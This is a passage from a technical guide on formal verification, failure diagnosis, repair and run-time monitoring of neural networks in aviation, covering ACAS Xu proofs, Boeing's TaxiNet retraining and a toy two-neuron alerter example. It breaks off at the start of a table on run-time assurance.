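Because there are only four combinations of neuron states, we can also describe the alerter's behaviour completely. It alerts exactly when x2 is greater than x1 + 0.2 and 2·x1 + x2 is less than 1.4. These inputs make up 20% of the square. R1 requires an alert on just over half of them (11% of the square). No requirement calls for an alert on the rest (9% of the square), and a search for violations of R1 and R2 would never have found these extra alerts.

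Tools can split the inputs instead of the neurons. If we compute interval bounds separately for the twelve cells of the earlier grid, eight pass. Two of the other four contain the fault, and two touch it at a single corner. This method works well when a network has few inputs, since the number of cells grows with the number of inputs as quickly as it did in the coverage grids.

Splitting neurons can also produce a huge number of cases, up to 2ⁿ for a network with *n* ReLU neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every network. In practice, many neurons stay on or off throughout the region being checked, as h1 does in R1's region, and don't need to be split.

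### Sound methods and complete methods

A method is sound if every property it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if it eventually proves or disproves every property it is given. Interval bounds are sound, but they are not complete, because they left R1 undecided. With enough splitting, they are both sound and complete, at least for ReLU networks and exact arithmetic. Completeness assumes unlimited time, though, so a complete tool can still time out without proving or disproving a property.

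Some tools in the competition have modes that are neither sound nor complete. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples and searches, and can report on that basis that a property holds. Its developer describes those results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an option that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Either may be useful, but a reviewer who reads that a property has been "verified" should ask what kind of method produced the result.

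### The ACAS Xu proofs

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, became the standard test case for these methods. Its original lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft) and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. It outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

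Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities:

1. Represent each ReLU neuron by two variables, its value before and after the activation function.
2. Add the input region and the opposite of the output condition, so that any solution is a violation.
3. Look for values that satisfy the linear part, and allow the two variables of a neuron to disagree with the ReLU function for the time being.
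4. Repair the disagreements one at a time. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split on it.
5. Stop when every neuron agrees, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which gives a proof.

Postponing the splits is what makes the method practical. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds fixed all the others. They checked ten properties:

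| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 | 8 and 3 hours |
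| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Undecided for 1 | Timed out |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a given region | Each proved for 1 | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

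The proofs of properties 3 and 4 are the most reassuring, since telling a pilot there is no conflict when traffic is straight ahead would be one of the worst errors such a system could make. Earlier checks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation does not cover the cases between the points tested.

The violations show that a counterexample still needs interpretation. For property 8, the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, and the engineers had to correct the property rather than the networks. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn after the intruder has moved far away.

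Reluplex also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks. The network was robust to changes of up to 0.025 in the first input, but not 0.05. It was robust to changes of up to 0.1 in the fifth. Proving the result for the fifth input took about four hours, compared with six seconds for a change of 0.01, because a larger region leaves more neurons that could be either on or off.

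Current tools work under much tighter time limits. The competition uses the same ten properties, which give 186 problems across the 45 networks, and allows 116 seconds for each problem. That limit comes from a six-hour budget for the whole set, so it doesn't show that every problem is now easy. But problems that took days in 2017 are routine entries, and another set in the competition consists of deliberately harder problems based on ACAS Xu.

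Ten properties cover only a small part of what a collision avoidance system should do. The lookup table specifies an answer for every point on its grid, and a developer might want to prove that the network agrees with it everywhere. One attempt, described by Christensen and colleagues, divided a slice of the input domain, with fixed speeds and no time left before loss of vertical separation, into 304,000 boxes. Checking boxes instead of individual points also covers the inputs between grid points. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete tool, checked the boxes first, and Reluplex and a second solver handled those it left undecided. At run time, the system can use a stored table for inputs in any box without a proof, an arrangement called a safety net.

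### A network that had already flown

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a check of a Boeing collision avoidance network. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which copy a table, this network had no table to copy. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for returning to the planned route and penalties for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft. It had flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

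The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one output, the turn rate, which is limited to 3° per second in either direction. The minimum separation was hard to state as a property because the distance between two aircraft depends on their movement as well as on the network's output. The team worked out when the distance would start to shrink for aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart. For equal speeds, this reduces to a simple comparison between the turn and the intruder's relative heading, which Marabou can handle. The team restricted the check to headings where the permitted turn rates could make a difference.

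Every intruder angle sampled had violations, cases in which the network could have kept the aircraft from getting closer but did not. This is probably because the training simulations rarely reached the 2,000-metre boundary with such headings, so the network had few examples to learn from.

They also checked six encounter scenarios, such as a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. The network violated expectations in five of them, but it always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They separately checked robustness around five input points. At one of these, a change of 0.02 in the scaled input values could switch the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. An aircraft following such advice might swing back and forth.

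A successful flight test had not revealed these behaviours, which is strong evidence that formal analysis can find what testing misses. However, Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the team fixed or sampled some of the angles. A clean result would therefore have covered only the values they chose, and would not have proved that the behaviours could not occur at others. A violation at the boundary also does not establish that a real encounter would reach that state.

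### From one output to a whole encounter

All of these proofs concern a single output. In flight, the output changes the aircraft's movement, which changes the next input. Closed-loop verification covers this whole cycle, whereas open-loop verification covers only the network.

The alerter shows why the difference matters. For closing speeds of at least 0.6, it starts to alert when x1 falls below 0.7 − x2/2, so it alerts later for faster traffic. Suppose an aircraft at top speed covers 0.05 of the distance scale per second. R1 requires the alert at x1 = 0.3, six seconds before the distance reaches zero, but the alerter does not start until about four seconds before. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, as in the ACAS X simulations, the alert required by R1 would be in time but the actual alert would be too late. If top speed covered only 0.025 of the scale per second, both would be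 in time. The open-loop proof does not distinguish between these cases.

The property being verified can include some of the physics. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out where each piece of vertical advice is safe to give. They approximated the boundaries of those regions with straight lines so that Reluplex could check whether the network ever gives unsafe advice.

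Full closed-loop methods follow sets of states through time:

1. Divide the possible states of the two aircraft into small cells.
2. Use a network verifier to find every piece of advice that the network could give in each cell.
3. Compute all the states that the aircraft could reach by the next decision, given that advice and the allowed pilot responses.
4. Repeat until the aircraft have passed each other or a reachable cell contains a collision.

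If no reachable cell contains a collision, the system is safe for those starting states, that model of the aircraft and that length of time. If one does, the collision may still be impossible, because the sets grow at each step and include states that no aircraft would reach.

Christensen and colleagues report that early work of this kind proved avoidance properties for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified open-source systems modelled on ACAS X. ACAS Xu is harder to verify because it switches between networks. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) explain in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that the choice of network depends on the previous advice and the time to loss of vertical separation. If a cell allows two pieces of advice, the tool has to follow both, and each may lead to a different network.

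In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues asked whether such a system can be verified even in principle. They used a simplified two-dimensional encounter and a tiny controller with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. Of about 185,000 critical blocks of states, they proved only 21,400 safe. More than 90% of the others contained a counterexample, so the low figure is mostly due to a poor controller rather than a weak method.

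### How large a network the tools can handle

The competition is a good guide to the networks that tools try to verify in 2025 and 2026. The last column shows each set's 2026 time budget divided by its number of problems.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes |
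| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 2 minutes |
| Large photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The sign reader's 49,152 inputs would put it between the last two rows. The table lists the sizes of problems that organisers set, which tools do not always solve. The VGG-16 problems vary from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and the easiest are far easier than you would expect from the number of parameters.

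Ladner and colleagues show more clearly how difficult proof is, using six image networks trained specifically to be provably robust. With up to 1,000 seconds per problem, the tool α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or 5%. For the worst network, the share was 14%. One of the other networks classified 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, but the tool could prove that the answer would stay the same for only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels out of 255. Networks trained in the ordinary way would usually be harder to verify.

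Verification is less advanced for transformers. The α,β-CROWN team, who supplied the transformer problems, had to cut the networks to two or three layers and replace one of the standard components. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues take the strict view that networks like ACAS Xu's cannot be certified for aircraft unless they can be verified exhaustively. Christensen and colleagues summarise the paper's comparison of tools as finding none that was both complete and scalable. The 2,994 problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided suggest that there is still no such tool.

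The component-life networks in the second row, supplied by Collins Aerospace, may be the most realistic target for aviation. They take sensor readings as inputs instead of images. Their properties include monotonicity and "if-then" statements, which require the predicted life to stay within an expected range when certain readings are in given ranges. An engineer who knows the component can specify these properties.

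### Properties that nobody can write

A proof covers only the property and input region it was written for. Proofs of both R1 and R2 would leave 63% of the alerter's square unexamined, and neither would cover inputs outside the ODD. Formal methods are therefore good at showing that a behaviour cannot occur, but only once someone has specified that behaviour. The exact map of the alerter's alerts avoids this problem, but only because the network has just two neurons.

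For images, it is hard even to specify the behaviour formally. The requirement "Recognise every sign less than 75 metres away" is clear in words, but nobody can define the set of pixel values that show such a sign. Researchers usually check local robustness around particular photographs instead. A proof may then show that changing each pixel of one photograph by up to 1/255 never alters the model's output, but it does not cover the next photograph from the same camera.

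A property based on camera movement is more meaningful, but so far it has been provable only for very small movements. One set in the competition tests movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025°. Theau and Ducoffe tested camera rolls of up to 30°, 120,000 times that rotation.

Another approach adds a second network that generates the images. One competition set does this for a controller that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, and its properties can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but as with a simulator, if the generator never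 produces a wet taxiway, the proof does not apply to one.

Cofer argues that simple networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs could be acceptable up to level A, if developers can justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense data. He does not expect complex vision networks to meet that standard yet. EASA's current guidance is more cautious and goes no higher than level C for either kind of network.

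### Arithmetic and software errors

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results. At two corners of the alerter's fault, (0.3, 0.8) and (0.2, 1), the exact score is 0 and the alerter should be silent. If the loop shown earlier runs in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, with the output computed in the same way, the score is about −3 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the first corner, where the program is silent, and about +2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the second, where it wrongly alerts.

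Rounding can also affect the verifier. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and restores its equations when the accumulated error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The competition changed its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the property's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another found a counterexample slightly outside the region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. If the output meets the failure condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

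A developer can reduce the problem by proving a margin. While h2 is off, the score is at least 0.1 in R1's region and at most −0.2 in R2's region, so rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ can't change either result. Proving only that y is above 0 would give less protection, especially if the airborne computer stores the weights with fewer digits than the verification computer. EASA's objective on transfer to the aircraft applies here, because changing a weight produces a different network, and the proof has to cover that network.

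Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, a late error in one tool made its counterexamples invalid. Its developer noticed because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to detect, since there is no input to try. The organisers therefore include 100 artificial problems with known answers and another set with counterexamples hidden where gradient searches are unlikely to find them. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. An applicant could run a tool on these problems before relying on it, then check the most important properties with a second tool that uses a different method.

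## Finding the cause and repairing the model

A test or a proof can show that the alerter stays silent at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1, where R1 requires an alert. The engineers then have to find out why, because the wrong remedy can waste months. For example, retraining a network will not fix a badly worded requirement.

### From a failure to its cause

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks. The first three in this table leave the training process alone.

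| Possible cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed version differs from the trained one | Run the same input through both | Correct the conversion and verify the deployed version again |
| The test is wrong | Work out the expected result again, and check the label and the simulator's settings | Correct the test |
| The requirement is wrong | Ask the system's engineers whether the output would be acceptable in service | Correct the requirement and its tests |
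| Training data are missing or mislabelled | Inspect the training examples nearest to the failing input | Collect or relabel data, then retrain |
| The model is too weak | See whether it gets such examples wrong even when the training data contain plenty of them | Use a larger model or better inputs |

Engineers can easily forget the first check because they usually investigate failures on a workstation. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that a model's performance guarantees still hold on the airborne computer. The third cause has also occurred in practice. After the ACAS Xu proofs, the engineers corrected one property instead of the networks that violated it.

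For the alerter, we suspect the training data, because R1 is clear, anyone can redo the arithmetic by hand, and the same two neurons can satisfy both requirements with a different weight. The training set may have contained no fast-closing aircraft near x1 = 0.3. The sign reader's model could be too weak if a sign 75 metres away fills only a few pixels of its input image. In that case, more photographs from the same camera would not help much.

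DO-178C practice has a similar list of causes for gaps in structural coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues give the same four causes as NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on code coverage. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, pairs each cause with an action.

| Cause of the gap | Action for conventional code | Problem with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Add the test | The training data may have the same gap, so the new test may fail |
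| Missing requirement | Add the requirement and its tests | The network's behaviour stays the same until someone retrains or repairs it |
| Dead code, which the software does not need | Remove it | One neuron can contribute to both wanted and unwanted outputs |
| Deactivated code, meant for other configurations | Show that such a configuration exists | Inputs switch neurons on and off, and no configuration setting controls them |

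The alerter illustrates the third row. If an engineer treated h2 as dead code and deleted it, R1 and R2 would both hold. But the alerter would alert on 32% of the square instead of 20%, including for an aircraft as far away as x1 = 0.7 if it closes at 0.95. The neuron h2 suppresses alerts for distant traffic, which may be useful even though nobody wrote a requirement for it.

A coverage gap is also a better starting point than a failed test, because it identifies a place in the code. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", and the programmer types B instead of A. All four tests pass, but they do not fully cover the code. The engineer goes back to the requirement to write the missing test, notices the mistake and corrects one letter. A failed test of a network identifies only an input, and the cause may be spread over many weights.

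### Ranking failures by their effect

A large network may have more failures than a team can repair at once. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) classify outputs by how they can lead to a hazardous state of the whole system. They compare each output with its requirement and with a separate safety threshold that engineers derive from the whole system. An output can miss its requirement without endangering anyone, or be accurate and still be hazardous.

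They also distinguish expected behaviour, which is consistent with what the developers saw during validation, from unexpected behaviour, which appears only in operation. This gives four modes. The examples are theirs, and three of them involve cars.

| | Accurate but hazardous | Hazardous because of an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The network locates lane markings correctly, but they are old markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make the lane edge seem too far away |
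| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require a right turn | The network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

In the earlier alerter example, traffic is at top speed and the pilot needs five seconds to respond. Silence breaks R1 at both x1 = 0.3 and x1 = 0.22. At 0.3, six seconds remain, so an alert could still come in time. At 0.22, only 4.4 seconds remain, so silence there also crosses the safety threshold.

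The modes do not include a severity scale. Smith and colleagues say that the effects depend on the system, so the severity has to come from that system's hazard assessment. An applicant could deal with hazardous outputs first, in order of severity, then failed requirements that cause no hazard, and then outputs that no requirement covers. Better data and training mainly address the expected modes, while handling the unexpected ones depends more on protection during flight.

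### A taxiing system, from failure to retraining

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied the whole process to a real prototype, Boeing's TaxiNet. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers using these estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. It gave the researchers the network without telling them which images it had used for training, so they did not know what the training data lacked.

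They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, so they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the run. It met this requirement in only 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9%.

Plotting the results against each condition revealed three patterns. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off at about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Its results varied erratically on clear, bright afternoons, which was harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those times. When they repeated the afternoon runs with shadows switched off in the simulator,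 the erratic results disappeared.

To check whether the controller was at fault, they fed it the aircraft's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates and repeated the failing runs. Every run succeeded, so all the failures came from the network.

They then retrained the network on several sets of simulated images. The first three new sets were the same size as Boeing's, and the last three added 20% more images to the general set.

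| Training data | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original images | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images from the full range of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same range, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images with extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| General set plus more general images | 85% | Not given |
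| General set plus images of conditions where failures were common | 82% | Not given |
| General set plus images of the intersection | 73% | Not given |

In the last row, adding pictures of a known problem made the system worse overall. The version that reached 86% also had regressions that the overall success rate did not show. It improved at the intersection, though it typically still strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other two new versions along the rest of the runway.

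Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system. The improvement from retraining may also be smaller elsewhere, because the new images came from the same simulated runway and much the same range of conditions as the test runs. Retraining also depends on someone finding the failure first. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a runway with yellow lines that confuse TaxiNet. The paper's method for predicting failures did poorly there because its training data included no runways with yellow lines.

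### Retraining on the failures alone

Retraining can cause a new fault. Suppose the developer retrains only the three numbers in the alerter's output formula (1, −3 and −0.2), using only the failing input (0.3, 1). Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score at that input. The constant −0.2 has the largest effect, so it changes most. When the numbers reach about 1.18, −2.92 and +0.06, the alerter correctly alerts at (0.3, 1), but it also alerts whenever both neurons are off, which includes test D and more than half of R2's region. For this reason, developers normally mix new examples with the old data.

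Adversarial training generates failures automatically. The developer attacks the network, adds the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, retrains, and usually repeats the process. According to Yang and colleagues, the retrained network mainly resists the kind of attack used in training. This fits their earlier result with DeepHunter's tests. Conversely, retraining on those tests did not repair the failures that gradient methods found. An attack that misses a fault cannot help to repair it. The single-step attack on test A ended at an input where the alerter behaves correctly, so adversarial training with that attack would have added no information about h2.

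### Changing weights directly

Direct repair leaves most of the network unchanged. *PRUNE* (2025) divides existing repair methods into retraining, modifying parameters and attaching a small patch network. A repaired model should give the right output on the known failures and otherwise behave as much like the original as possible. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) argues that a patch has to be small enough that the rest of the safety case remains valid.

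Changing one weight, the one on h2, from −3 to −1.5 is enough to repair the alerter. With both neurons on, the score is then 1.3 − 2.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. Its lowest value in R1's region is 0.05, at (0.3, 1). With h2 off, the score in that region is still at least 0.1, so R1 now holds throughout the region. R2 still holds because its proof works for any negative weight on h2.

The repair also changes the score for some inputs that neither requirement covers. At (0.33, 0.9) the score rises from −0.32 to 0.025, so the alerter now alerts where it did not before. The table compares this repair with three others.

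| Repair | Lowest score in R1's region | Share of the square where the output changes | New alerts that no requirement calls for | Can a faster approach still cancel an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change −3 to −1.5 | 0.05 | 2.4% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Change −3 to −1 | 0.1 | 4% | 3% | No |
| Delete h2 | 0.1 | 12% | 11% | No |
| Add a rule that forces an alert in R1's region | Rule overrides the score | 1% | None | Yes |

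The last column matters because −1.5 only partly removes the cause. With both neurons on, the score still falls as closing speed rises. At x1 = 0.35, the repaired alerter alerts when x2 is 0.6 but not when x2 is 0.9, as it did before the repair. Only −1 or deletion removes this behaviour, and both change more outputs. The added rule changes the fewest outputs, but it hides the fault without correcting the network.

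Finding the smallest repair is hard in general because each candidate repair needs its own proof that the property holds for every input in a region. *Security Properties* considers whether changing at most *k* weights can make the property hold. For weights that can take only a finite set of values, the paper places this problem in a complexity class one level above NP and conjectures that it is among the hardest in that class.

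The paper also notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round. For the alerter, any weight above −5/3 satisfies R1, so a tool looking for the smallest change might choose −1.66. If the airborne computer stores weights in steps of 0.25, rounding gives −1.75, and the fault returns because the score at (0.3, 1) falls to −0.025. A weight of −1.5 satisfies R1 and needs no rounding.

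Some recent tools guarantee their repairs, but the guarantees cover different things. *WARP* (2026) repairs networks that process text. It guarantees the right label for each listed failure, preserves the network's behaviour on a second list of examples, and calculates a distance around each repaired example within which the label stays the same. It guarantees nothing about inputs far from those examples. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use bounds on whole sets of inputs to stop a network from treating similar people differently. They report that the repair generalised to as much as 93.16% of the input space, which would still leave many inputs to check in an aircraft.

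*DeepProv* (2025) shows how much the location of a repair can matter. On a digit classifier, adjusting selected neurons in all three layers raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 5.3% to 73.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.7% to 97.1%. Repairing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack to 63.7%, while repairing only the second raised it to 10.8%.

### Repairs that look several steps ahead

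In a control system, the harmful output may come well before the failure. A car may already be going too fast to stop when it reaches the point where a test detects the problem. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, handle this by working backwards:

1. Compute all the states that the system could reach, step by step, until one may be unsafe.
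2. Look for another action at that point that keeps the system safe.
3. If there is none, go back a step and search again, looking one step further ahead.
4. Combine the changes from all the failures into one controller, and repeat the analysis from the earliest step they affect.

ReachECO corrects controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each. It stores its corrections as a patch, so the controller's output stays exactly the same in every cell it doesn't correct.

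In a test on adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When given the states that make a collision unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the behaviour. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller also led to a proof of safety, but changed about 97% of the behaviour. Without that information about unavoidable collisions, ReachECO changed about 13%, whereas a method based on further reinforcement learning changed 41% and produced no controller that was safe in every test.

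In another task, 1,000 simulated runs of a car showed no unsafe behaviour, yet the analysis could not prove the controller safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells and then obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether those cells contained rare failures or whether the analysis was too cautious. The systems in these experiments have few dimensions, and the proofs depend on the model of the vehicle's motion. The method is therefore more promising for collision avoidance than for a network that reads camera images.

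### Narrowing the operating domain

If no repair works, the developer can remove the failing conditions from the ODD. The alerter's fault occurs only at closing speeds of 0.8 or more, so ending the ODD just below 0.8 would exclude it. This would also exclude half of R1's region, including the fastest traffic. The pilot would still encounter traffic at the excluded speeds, so the system would have to recognise it and have another way of warning the pilot.

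The operator must be able to apply the restriction. An operator could keep TaxiNet switched off in the early morning, since this requires only a clock. Excluding runway intersections is much less practical for a system that has to taxi around an airport.

### Testing the repaired model

After correcting ordinary code, a team reruns its tests under its procedures for code changes and can often show which functions the change could affect. Retraining may alter every weight, so no part of the network is clearly unaffected. AVSI's fundamental questions for certification include when retraining is necessary and how much is needed. Direct repair makes it easier to show what a change could affect. For example, changing the weight on h2 cannot affect inputs that leave h2 off, and these make up half of the alerter's square.

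The other half needs a full regression run. Tests A to E give the same alerts and silences after the change to −1.5, so they don't show what happens at (0.33, 0.9). Comparing the old and new versions directly shows far more. On 10,000 random inputs, the two would differ about 240 times, and about 140 of those cases would be alerts that no requirement calls for. The comparison needs no labels, but someone has to review the differences. The team also has to repeat any proofs.

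The failing input should stay in the regression tests permanently, but the repaired model's error rate has to be measured on a test set that was not used in the repair. Each further repair will need another such test set, so a project that expects several rounds has to reserve several at the start or keep collecting data as it goes.

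## Containing unintended behaviour in operation

A repaired network may pass every test and still contain undiscovered faults. Engineers can build protection around the network to keep the aircraft safe when an output is wrong. Most of this protection starts with a monitor, which is separate software that checks the network while it runs. Collins Aerospace sorts monitors by whether they measure the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, or the state of the whole aircraft.

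### Monitoring the inputs

The simplest monitor checks whether each input is inside the ODD, which for the alerter means that x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1. It rejects an aircraft at x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 1.4, where the alerter is wrongly silent, but accepts the failing input (0.3, 1.0), which is inside the ODD.

An ODD monitor can only check conditions that something on the aircraft measures. Distance and speed are easy to measure, but a runway detector's monitor would also have to recognise fog and rain, perhaps with a second network. Even a perfect check may not help much. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested was wrong almost as often inside the permitted approach path as outside it.

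Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the ODD permits them. One method flags inputs whose surprise, the distance from the training activity used in surprise coverage, exceeds a set limit. In the earlier example, with tests A, B and D as the training data, a limit of 0.2 would flag the failing input but also (0.05, 1.0), where the alerter is right. A limit of 0.28 would separate the two, but only someone who already knew about the fault could choose it.

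This kind of monitor misses errors on inputs that resemble the training data. If the training data had included aircraft near (0.3, 1.0) with the wrong label, the alerter would have learned not to alert there, and the monitor would have accepted the input.

### Monitoring the network's activity and confidence

An activation-pattern monitor records which combinations of neurons were on during training and flags any new combination. NASA (2024) describes a tool, Prophecy, that infers rules from a trained network under which a given activation pattern implies a property of the output. A more selective monitor could use these rules and accept only inputs that match one.

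If the training data are tests A, B and D, no training input turns on both of the alerter's neurons, so the monitor flags the failing input. If the training data also include test C, which turns on both, the monitor accepts every input that produces this pattern, including all those that trigger the fault. Corrupted images pose a similar problem, because the person detector made many errors on them without unusual neuron coverage.

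Uncertainty monitors flag outputs in which the model has low confidence. For the alerter, a rough equivalent is to flag any score within 0.1 of zero. This catches the 44% of the silent triangle in R1's region that lies nearest its edge. It misses the failing input, where the score is −0.4 and the alerter is wrong by a wide margin.

### Limits on the output and independent channels

An output limit rejects or cuts back any command outside a set range. For example, the Boeing collision avoidance network could turn the aircraft by at most 3° per second. This limit rules out violent manoeuvres but still allows a turn towards the intruder at up to that rate.

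The alerter has only two outputs, and both are valid, so a range limit cannot catch its fault. A limit on changes in the output helps slightly. If the system keeps an alert on for as long as the traffic is getting closer and faster, the alert stays on when an aircraft accelerates from (0.35, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.9). An aircraft that approaches at x2 = 1 throughout still gets no alert at x1 = 0.3, because there is no earlier alert to keep on.

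A redundant system compares the network's output with that of a second channel that does the same job by other means. If each channel is wrong in 1% of approaches and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only one approach in 10,000. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from a shared cause, such as low sun in a shared camera, both are wrong in at least one approach in 1,000. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to share errors. The system needs a third channel or a safe default for when two channels disagree, because the disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

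The table compares five monitors on three inputs to the alerter, again with A, B and D as the training data. The R1 rule in the last row is the one added in the comparison of repairs. It forces an alert whenever R1's conditions hold.

| Monitor | (0.3, 1.0): wrongly silent, inside the ODD | (0.1, 1.4): wrongly silent, outside the ODD | (0.05, 1.0): correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Missed | Flagged | Accepted |
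| Distance from training activity above 0.2 | Flagged | Flagged | False alarm |
| New activation pattern | Flagged | Flagged | False alarm |
| Score within 0.1 of zero | Missed | Missed | Accepted |
| R1 rule | Corrected | Corrected | No change |

### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous errors should be rare, so even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a network mishandles one encounter in 10,000, and a monitor detects 95% of these errors but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters. Over 10,000 encounters, the monitor would raise about 101 alarms, and about one would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

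Video makes this harder. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm on one frame in 1,000 means almost two a minute. A designer can require several alarms in a row, which delays the response by a fraction of a second. But consecutive frames are so alike that false alarms also tend to come in a row.

The disruption an alarm causes depends on how the system responds to it. Switching off an advisory display leaves the pilot without help for a while, whereas breaking off a landing uses fuel and sends the aircraft back into traffic. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload. Pilots may also come to distrust a system whose alerts are usually false.

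### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance combines a monitor with a safe alternative. In the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues place a mechanism between the primary controller and the aircraft. In each cycle, the mechanism receives the aircraft's state and the primary controller's command, passes the command on if the command is safe, and otherwise replaces or modifies it. The mechanism does not depend on how the primary controller works, so it can supervise a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot.

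For the alerter, the R1 rule does this job. It needs the following parts:

| Part | Task | Effect of a failure | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
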